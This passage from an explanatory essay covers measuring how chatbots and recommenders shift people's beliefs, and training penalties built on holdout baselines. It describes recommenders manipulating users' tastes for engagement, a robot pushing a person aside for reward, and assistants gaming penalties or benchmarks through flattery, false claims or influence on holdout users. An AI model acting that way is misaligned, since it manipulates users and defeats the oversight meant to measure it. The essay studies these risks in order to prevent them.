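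Applying conditional averages to people outside the trial is also risky. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that an estimate from participants can be wrong for the wider population if something that affects how people respond also affects whether they take part. Researchers can correct for this if they have measured the relevant traits and people of every kind had some chance of participating. Facebook users who would not give up their accounts at any price had no such chance, so any estimate of how leaving would affect them is an extrapolation.

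The average would be enough if the system had the same effect on everyone. Holland suggested a partial test of this assumption: divide the population into groups and compare their average effects. If the averages differ, the assumption is false. If they don't, it becomes more plausible, but people within each group could still respond in opposite ways. We hardly need the test for a yes-or-no answer, because each person's answer either changes or stays the same. An average shift of 5.6 percentage points must therefore come from some people changing their answers and others not.

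### A range for one person's effect

We could try to calculate a range that probably contains Ana's own effect, instead of giving her the average for people like her. Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, developed a way to do this that does not require an accurate model of people's opinions. *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) credits them with the first method of this kind for individual effects.

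Ana used the assistant and ended with a rating of 60, so the missing number is what her rating would have been without it. The researchers use some of the people who did not get the assistant to train a model that predicts a range of likely ratings from a person's traits. They test the model on the rest of that group and record how far each person's actual rating falls outside or inside the predicted range. They use these distances to calculate how much to widen the range so that it would contain about 90% of people's ratings. If the model predicts poorly, the ranges get wider. Then they predict a range for Ana, widen it by that amount, and subtract it from 60 to get a range for the assistant's effect on her.

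If ratings have an SD of 25 points and people's ratings at the start and end of the year have a correlation of 0.8, a model that predicts Ana's final rating from her first will typically be off by about 15 points. If it predicts that she would have ended at 50 without the assistant, the 90% range is roughly 25 to 75. The corresponding range for the assistant's effect on her is −15 to +35, which includes the example's true effect of +10 but also zero and a sizeable negative effect.

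For someone outside the trial, both ratings are missing. The simplest method is to calculate a range for each rating and combine their extremes into a range for the effect. With the same figures and an average effect of 3 points, that range runs from about −56 to +62. Lei and Candès also propose a method that calculates effect ranges for people in the trial, who each have one known rating, and trains a model to predict those ranges from people's traits. In their simulations, this produced much shorter ranges that still contained the true effect about as often as intended, although the version that did best has no formal guarantee.

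The guarantee for people in the trial holds for any sample size if researchers assign treatment at random and everyone complies. In practice, people ignore their assignments or drop out. Researchers can get around non-compliance by studying intention-to-treat effects, but they cannot recover the answers of people who never finished the survey. With such problems, or without randomization, the ranges are only approximately right and depend on further assumptions, such as that the researchers measured every trait that affects both who gets the treatment and how they respond.

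Even in an ideal trial, the coverage guarantee holds only on average across people. Ranges with 90% coverage overall might contain the true effect for 94% of ordinary users but only 54% of the tenth of users who are unpredictable. Lei and Candès acknowledge this and cite a proof that, without further assumptions, no useful method can guarantee the same coverage for every kind of person. This is a serious limitation if the unpredictable users are the ones we worry about most, such as people in a mental health crisis.

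The authors also applied their method to more than 10,000 synthetic records modelled on the National Study of Learning Mindsets, a large randomized trial of a behavioural intervention. None of the ranges lay entirely above zero until the authors reduced the intended coverage to below about 75%, and none lay entirely below zero even at 50%. At the usual 90% or 95%, they could not have said that the intervention had helped or harmed any particular individual. Because the data were synthetic, we can learn little from this about the real intervention, but it gives a fair idea of how much can be learned from the method with a sample of that size.

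In *Cross-World Assumption and Refining Prediction Intervals for Individual Treatment Effects*, Bodik, Huang and Yu (2025) write that existing ranges for individual effects are either "extremely wide" or come without guarantees. They address this by making an assumption about the correlation between a person's outcomes with and without treatment. In their example of a drug for high blood pressure, someone with stiff arteries will tend to have higher blood pressure than similar patients whether or not she takes the drug. If most of the differences between patients work this way, the two outcomes will be strongly correlated and the drug's effect will vary little from person to person.

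The table shows how much depends on this correlation. It assumes an average effect of 3 points, bell-shaped distributions and 15 points of unexplained variation in each arm. The results of the trial would be the same in every row.

| Assumed correlation between a person's two ratings | SD of individual effects | Range containing 90% of individual effects |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 30 | −46 to +52 |
| 0 | 21 | −32 to +38 |
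| 0.5 | 15 | −22 to +28 |
| 0.9 | 7 | −8 to +14 |
| 1 | 0 | +3 for everyone |

In tests on simulated and real data, Bodik and colleagues often got ranges less than a third as wide as those from other methods. But nobody can estimate the correlation directly, since nobody has both ratings from the same person. Bodik and colleagues suggest trying several plausible values, or setting a minimum using a smaller group of people whom researchers know much more about. A positive correlation seems safe to assume for political attitudes, because a stubborn or trusting person is likely to be so with or without a chatbot. Choosing 0.9 over 0.5 is much harder to justify, and even at 0.9 the range includes zero.

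### Switching a system on and off for one person

We could give Ana the assistant for a while, take it away, and repeat this many times. Medical researchers call this an N-of-1 trial. It can work without any other participants, but only if Ana's response is stable and there is no carry-over between phases, the two assumptions Holland spelled out for the light switch. Randomizing the order of the phases doesn't prevent carry-over, but it helps with the first assumption, because a change in the news is then as likely to fall in a phase with the assistant as in one without it.

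Suppose the algorithm's effect on one X user is 0.12 SD, the average in the trial, and that it appears fully within seven weeks and disappears fully within seven weeks of switching the algorithm off. Suppose also that the attitude survey has a test-retest reliability of 0.8, so 20% of the variance in a single score is random noise. The difference between two scores has twice as much noise variance, or 0.4. After n pairs of phases, each with the algorithm on for one phase and off for the other, the standard error of her average difference is √(0.4/n). Reducing it to 0.06 SD, half the effect, would take about 111 pairs. At 14 weeks a pair, her trial would last about 30 years.

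Even then, the chance of a statistically significant result would be only about 50%. An 80% chance would take about 218 pairs, or 58 years. These figures are optimistic because they assume that nothing but the feed would change her opinions over those decades.

More frequent surveys would help up to a point. If she took ten surveys in each phase and their errors were independent, 11 pairs would be enough and the trial would last about three years. But the errors would not be independent, because she would remember her earlier answers, and an argument with her brother might affect her answers for a whole week. Shorter phases would also save time, but a week on the algorithmic feed may have much less effect than seven weeks.

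Carry-over is the bigger problem, and the accounts people follow because of X's algorithm are a likely source of it. If half of this woman's effect remained at the end of each phase without the algorithm, the measured difference would shrink to 0.06 SD. Detecting it equally well would take four times as many pairs, or about 119 years. If all of the effect remained, the phases would look the same from the first switch onwards, and the trial would show no effect however long it lasted, even though the algorithm had permanently changed her.

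On/off trials work much better when an effect appears quickly, disappears quickly and is easy to measure often. Suppose a man wants to know whether autoplay makes him watch more videos. An app could turn it on or off at random each day and record his viewing time. If his time varies by about 30 minutes from day to day and autoplay adds 15, then 32 pairs of days would bring the standard error down to 7.5 minutes, giving him a reasonable answer in about nine weeks. This answer would still be an average across his days, so it wouldn't show whether autoplay affected him on any particular day.

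The same approach might work for persuasion if each conversation covers a new subject. Suppose Ana has 40 nine-minute conversations on 40 unrelated policies, and the chatbot tries to persuade her in a random half of them and stays neutral in the rest. If her ratings again have 15 points of unexplained variation, the standard error of her average effect is about 4.7 points. If persuasion moves her by 10 points on average, six hours of conversation would give a rough idea of how persuadable she is. Teng and colleagues used a small version of this design in their study of moral judgments but reported averages across people.

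However, Ana might become wary after the first few attempts to persuade her, and her later responses would then be a poor guide to her earlier ones. The result would also be an average over 20 topics. It would not show how far a year with her own assistant had moved her on the carbon tax, because she has lived through that year only once.

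## Could holdout data supply the baseline for training?

Training may not require knowing what happened to each person. It adjusts a system using results from many users at once, so errors about individuals could cancel out. Whether a holdout's averages are enough depends on how training uses them.

### A penalty built on a model of the user

Carroll and colleagues proposed learning the baseline from a platform's logs instead of a holdout. The logs record what the platform offered each user and what the user chose, but they don't show the user's tastes. The researchers therefore assumed that people tend to pick what they like best, with some randomness. They then trained a model to infer the tastes that, under this assumption, best explained each user's next choice.

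The trained model can simulate a user. A new recommender offers some items, the model picks one, the choice joins the user's history, and the cycle repeats. Averaging many such runs gives a forecast of how the recommender would change the user's tastes. If the recommender picks items at random, the forecast approximates the user's natural preference shift. Ideally, this baseline would show how the user's tastes would develop with access to all available content and full control over the process, but nobody can collect data on a user in that position.

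Forecasts that start from today miss some of the damage, because earlier recommenders have already shaped today's users. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained another model to infer a user's original tastes from her later choices. This let them simulate her whole history under a different recommender, giving a separate baseline for each user. But no log contains one person's choices under two recommenders, so researchers can check these baselines directly only on artificial users whose tastes they set themselves.

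The penalty compares two sets of tastes for the same user:

D = Σ E[x·u(policy) − x·u(safe)]

Here the policy is the recommender's rule for choosing what to show, and x is the item the user picks under it. The user's tastes under the policy are u(policy), and u(safe) is what they would have been under the random recommender. Items and tastes are both lists of numbers, and multiplying them measures how well they match. E is an average over users and chance, and Σ adds up the time steps. If a user watches a violent video that scores 9 by her tastes under the policy but would score 2 by her tastes under the random recommender, the video adds 7 to D. A podcast that suits both sets of tastes equally adds nothing, even if she would never have found it herself.

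Carroll and colleagues trained a long-run recommender with and without penalties for departing from users' original and natural tastes. In the table, the true scores use the artificial users' actual tastes, and the estimated scores use the tastes the learned model inferred. The last row is calculated from the published scores.

| Tastes used for scoring | True, no penalty | True, with penalty | Estimated, no penalty | Estimated, with penalty |
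|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | 7.49 | 5.28 | 5.58 | 5.42 |
| Original | −0.08 | 6.21 | 1.28 | 5.57 |
| Natural | −1.09 | 4.57 | 2.05 | 3.88 |
| D (first row minus third) | 8.58 | 0.71 | 3.53 | 1.54 |

Every figure comes from a simulation. The penalties removed most of D but also reduced engagement by about 30%, which a company would notice. The learned model ranked the two recommenders correctly, but its estimate of D for the unpenalized recommender was only about 41% of the true value. Real users would probably be harder to model, since the simulated users followed a simple rule for choosing items and a fairly simple one for changing their tastes.

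### Removing the reward for changing the user

A developer could make sure that the system gains nothing from a change, instead of penalizing it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls a person's preferences a "delicate state", meaning that it is hard to specify which preferences would be desirable and that deliberate attempts to change them can easily do harm. Its path-specific objective removes the part of the reward that reaches the system through changes in the delicate state.

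In their example, a robot tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person is blocking it. With ordinary training, the robot learns to push the person into the river. A path-specific objective scores each plan as though the person stayed there, so pushing gains nothing and the robot goes the long way. If the person falls into the river by accident, the robot takes the short way.

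With a recommender, the user's tastes take the place of the person on the path. The reward for next month's recommendations is calculated as if her tastes had developed in some default way, so getting her hooked on violent videos this month doesn't increase later reward. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the default: simulate how her tastes would develop under a trustworthy policy, use a rule for how tastes usually drift, or hold her tastes at their current state. Holdout data could inform the first two.

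An inaccurate default still removes the incentive as long as the system's actions can't affect that default, so this method tolerates errors better than D. But beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't identify the reward the method needs. A woman may come back next week because this week's recommendations were good, and the objective gives the system credit for that. Calculating the reward therefore requires knowing what she would click on next week if she had the loyalty that the real recommendations earned and the tastes that the default would have produced. No experiment can produce that combination, so developers have to simulate it.

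Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. All three defaults slowed the change in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy. However, the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed them somewhat. The method removes the incentive to change people but not the side effects of ordinary recommendations. The researchers suggest that political beliefs may be fairly robust to such side effects, but they concede that the content someone finds most interesting could also radicalize them. A holdout would be useful here because it measures changes whether or not the system had an incentive to cause them.

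### A check before release

A developer can learn a lot from an average effect when deciding whether a system is fit for release. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes such a test, which compares people who interact with a model with people in a condition without AI. It separately counts those who move further towards the view the model promotes and those who switch sides after starting out opposed. The results are odds ratios. If 30% of opponents switched sides with the AI and 20% without it, the odds would be 30 to 70 and 20 to 80, a ratio of about 1.7.

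A developer can test a safeguard in the same way. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports a trial of an interface that points out a chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants moved an average of 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting without the interface, and 3.3 points with it. Everyone talked with the manipulative chatbot, so the 12-point difference is the effect of the interface. The trial doesn't measure how far people would have moved with no chatbot.

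People who had the interface also varied widely in how far they moved (SD 22.6 points). If their movements followed a bell curve, about 30% of them still moved further towards the chatbot's view than the average person without the interface. Some of this variation is ordinary inconsistency in how people answer, but a developer can't conclude from the average that the interface protects everyone.

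Testing many versions of a system can make a check unreliable. Suppose a developer releases any version with a measured shift below 0.02 SD, and the measurement has a standard error of 0.05 SD. A version that really shifts people by 0.1 SD will pass about 5% of the time. If the developer tries 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about two in three. Retesting the successful version on new participants would catch most of these mistakes.

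### A penalty on the average shift

A developer could also add a penalty on the square of the average effect to the training objective. In the earlier four-person example, the average shift was 5 points, so the penalty would be 5², or 25. To calculate it, the developer would need only the average outcome in each arm of a trial.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a limit of this kind, building on Carroll's work. The distance between a person's expected preferences under a system and under a baseline system must stay within one limit at every moment and within another when added up over time. With limits of 2 points in any month and 12 points added up over a year, a system could keep someone's expected rating 1 point from the baseline for the whole year. Kanwal and Tran did not test the idea. A developer who used a holdout to estimate the expected preferences would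 limit the average shift in a group.

Google has probably come closest to this. When it ranks ads, it uses group estimates of how ads change people's later willingness to click. No company appears to have published a training run that penalizes a recommender or chatbot for changing people's beliefs or tastes, as measured against a holdout.

The two arms are not enough to calculate D, because D multiplies the item a user chose under the policy by the tastes she would have had under the random recommender, and each user is in only one arm. Suppose x is 1 for a thriller and −1 for a comedy, and u is 1 for a user who prefers thrillers and −1 for one who prefers comedies. Under the policy, half of users prefer and choose thrillers, and half prefer and choose comedies. Under the random recommender, half prefer each.

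| What the recommender did | x·u(policy), for everyone | x·u(safe), for everyone | D per time step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left everyone's tastes alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reversed everyone's tastes | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The trial's results would be the same in both rows. In general, the average of x·u(safe) is the average of x times the average of u(safe), plus the covariance between them. The covariance measures whether people who choose more thrillers under the policy are also the ones who would have liked thrillers more without it. The two arms supply the averages but not the covariance. Carroll and colleagues instead assume that the starting tastes inferred from a user's choices are enough to link what happens under the policy to what would have happened without it. This assumption may be sensible, but a larger holdout would not test it.

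A penalty on the average shift can be calculated without this assumption, but it misses changes that cancel out. If 50 of 100 users favour a policy and the system reverses all 100 users' views, 50 still favour it afterwards. Every group statistic, including the average and the spread, is unchanged, so the penalty is zero.

Surveying people before they use the system would reveal this. None of the original supporters would still favour the policy, whereas most original supporters in the holdout would. But suppose that without the system 10 supporters and 10 opponents would have changed their minds anyway, and that with it a different 10 on each side do. Even after splitting people by their original view, a researcher would see no difference between users and the holdout. Yet 40 of the 100 users would hold a different opinion than they would have without the system. More information about users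 can narrow the range of possible values for how many people the system changed, as it did for the share of X users whose answers the algorithm changed.

### Calibrating a user simulator

Holdout data could be more useful for correcting a simulator like the one Carroll and colleagues trained on logs, in which the recommender chose what to show each user partly based on the user's earlier choices. A randomized trial offers an independent test. A developer could simulate the holdout group from its members' initial tastes or opinions, compare the forecast with what happened, and adjust the model. If the model underestimated the difference between the arms by more than half, as it did for D in the simulation, the trial could reveal the error.

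Logs of choices would not be enough for this test because, as Carroll and colleagues note, different beliefs about a user's preferences can imply exactly the same choices. Someone may keep choosing comedies because she loves them or because she has given up on finding a good thriller. To distinguish these explanations, a developer could ask users in both arms to rate the same unfamiliar films. The developer could also use the ratings to check whether the assumed link between tastes and choices is roughly right.

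Carroll and colleagues chose a random recommender as their baseline, and Kalra's trial in India gave real people randomly selected posts. A developer with such data could compare the simulator's forecast for random recommendations with what people did. But the trial took the personalized feed away from people who had already used it, so it can't show how tastes develop in someone who never had one.

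A simulator that fits today's users may also fail under a recommender that treats them differently. When Carroll and colleagues trained an unpenalized recommender on their learned simulator, its estimated score by users' natural tastes was 1.48, but its true score was −1.83. The estimate was close for a penalized recommender trained in the same way (4.41, against a true score of 4.43), probably because that recommender kept users closer to situations in the simulator's training data. A developer could guard against such errors by trying each new recommender on a small random group and updating the simulator with the results.

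Even with all this, the simulator's predictions about individuals would go beyond the data, because many simulators can reproduce both arms of a trial perfectly but differ in which users they predict changed. Calibration can correct the simulator's forecasts for groups, but a developer who uses the simulator to penalize changes in one person is still relying on its assumptions.

### A target for each user

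Because training averages over so many people, a noisy guess at each person's baseline could be good enough if the penalty were proportional to the effect. But a penalty of 1 for every point by which an assistant raises someone's support for a tax is also a reward of 1 for every point by which it lowers it. To discourage changes in both directions, the developer needs to penalize something like the square of the effect on each person.

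The average of the squares depends on how individual effects vary, which cannot be determined from the two arms. In the four-person example, effects of −10, 0, +10 and +20 give an average square of 150. Effects of −20, −10, +20 and +30 would produce the same trial results but give an average square of 450. The developer would have no evidence for choosing between the two penalties, even though one is three times as large as the other.

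Using the holdout's average as everyone's target avoids that choice, but it would reward the assistant for interfering with users who would naturally change more or less than average. Suppose a user would naturally move by 0.3 on some scale, while the average movement in the holdout is 0. The squared penalty is 0.3², or 0.09, if the assistant leaves her alone, and zero if it stops her from changing. A penalty on the group's average shift avoids this problem, because the average stays at zero when the assistant leaves everyone alone.

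A more precise target reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If people with her traits move by 0.2 on average, the penalty for leaving her alone is only 0.01, but the assistant still minimizes its penalty by holding her at 0.2. The developer could instead penalize only outcomes outside a plausible range. In the earlier example, a 90% range for Ana's rating without the assistant ran from about 25 to 75. If she would have ended at 50 without the assistant, it could move her about 25 points in either direction without penalty.

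Another option is to use each person's own starting point as the baseline, which a developer can at least measure. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can lead to "lock-in", where a system preserves preferences that a person would otherwise outgrow. In one example, a man initially endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. A therapy chatbot trained to satisfy his initial preferences might encourage those thoughts, even if he would have come to question them himself.

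Path-specific objectives don't compare a user's actual tastes with a target, so they don't reward a system for keeping those tastes from changing. If the default is the average user's tastes, however, the recommender will learn to choose what the average user would like. It would have no reason to manipulate a user who loves opera, but it might stop recommending opera to her.

### Friends, new models and the cost of going without

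All four uses depend on the holdout, but a system can influence people in the holdout through their friends, as the voting message on Facebook did. The measured difference then understates how much users differ from how they would be if the system didn't exist. Kanwal and Tran point out that when people's preferences affect one another, a system's influence cannot be reduced to its separate effects on individuals.

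Training could make this error larger. If the penalty depends on the difference between users and the holdout, an assistant can lower it by helping users write posts that persuade their friends in the holdout. If users moved by 10 points and the holdout by 9, the measured effect would be only 1 point. Researchers could withhold the system from whole towns or schools instead of scattered individuals, but they would need many more participants, because people in the same town tend to be alike and hear the same news.

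The estimates also go out of date. Judging by the British persuasion trials, a penalty calibrated on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o would have been about a quarter too small for the version released seven months later. The baseline changes too, as new events affect people's opinions. A company could update the baseline by surveying a standing holdout every few months, but the measured effect would still be that of the models people had used up to then. A year-long trial therefore can't show how a model released this week will affect people over the next year.

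Withholding a useful system can also harm the people in the holdout. Someone might miss out on help with a job application, or on medical advice that would have sent her to a doctor. Companies could limit the harm by compensating people or by withholding only features that matter less, but the features that influence people most may also be the most useful.

The size of the holdout depends on how detailed the estimates need to be. A company with 100 million users would need to hold out only about 6,800 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.034 SD, because the comparison group would be so large. Equally precise estimates for each of 1,000 kinds of user would require holding out about 6.8 million people, and still would not provide a baseline for any individual user.

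### Is the absence of AI the right standard?

Suppose a man's belief in a false conspiracy theory would rise from 40 to 70 on a 100-point scale if he didn't use a chatbot. Instead, he asks a chatbot about the theory, gets accurate information and ends up at 45. A penalty for departing from the baseline would treat the difference as 25 points of unwanted influence. Even a perfect baseline can measure only how much the chatbot changed him, not whether the change was bad.

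Kanwal and Tran accept that the right comparison depends on the setting, and suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor. They also warn that a baseline without intervention is inadequate when someone's existing path involves addiction, discrimination or violence. Carroll and Foote's team compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI should serve. Each either allowed undesirable influence or was so cautious that the AI would often do nothing. The team is still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another in acceptable ways without having settled which preferences to serve.

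*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes using deliberative polls as the standard. In these polls, a representative sample of citizens answers questions about policy, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions competing experts and then answers the same policy questions again. This standard is appealing because people who disagree about a policy might still agree that the process is a fair way to change someone's mind.

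The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects including energy, taxation, voting and how chatbots should behave. They had each of 4,088 US participants talk with one of six leading models. Three-quarters discussed the proposals, for ten minutes on average, and the rest discussed travel. The researchers didn't tell the models to persuade anyone.

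Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after conversations with the chatbots. The association was statistically significant for the general political questions (p = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (p = 0.01). Hewitt and colleagues found no such association among people who had discussed travel. This is decent evidence that the subject of the conversation mattered, but the travel group was only a third as large, so a similar association would have been harder to detect. The association also reflects the pattern of changes across proposals, not their size, so the chatbots could have moved people much more or much less than opinion shifted in the polls.

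The spread of opinions also changed differently in the polls and the chatbot conversations, which the average changes don't show. In the polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale, but it hardly changed after the chatbot conversations (+0.03). The overall spread of opinions fell in the polls and rose by about 0.1 points after the conversations, though the rise did not differ significantly from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more inclined than other citizens to tell people what they want to hear, but they didn't test this.

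A developer could replace the holdout's average with the average change in a deliberative poll, and penalize a chatbot for departing from it. Hewitt and colleagues advise against using their benchmark as a target for optimization. A chatbot and a poll could produce similar changes in opinion by different means. A model trained to reproduce 65 known results might learn to push people towards them with flattery or false claims, and score well without leaving anyone better informed.

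The polls also cover few of the subjects people discuss with chatbots, and their results go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed too much since the last poll. A chatbot might also improve on a poll by giving people information that the briefing material lacked, and it would be a mistake to penalize that difference. The researchers recommend investigating large differences one at a time, and they would be especially concerned about any that benefit the model's developer.
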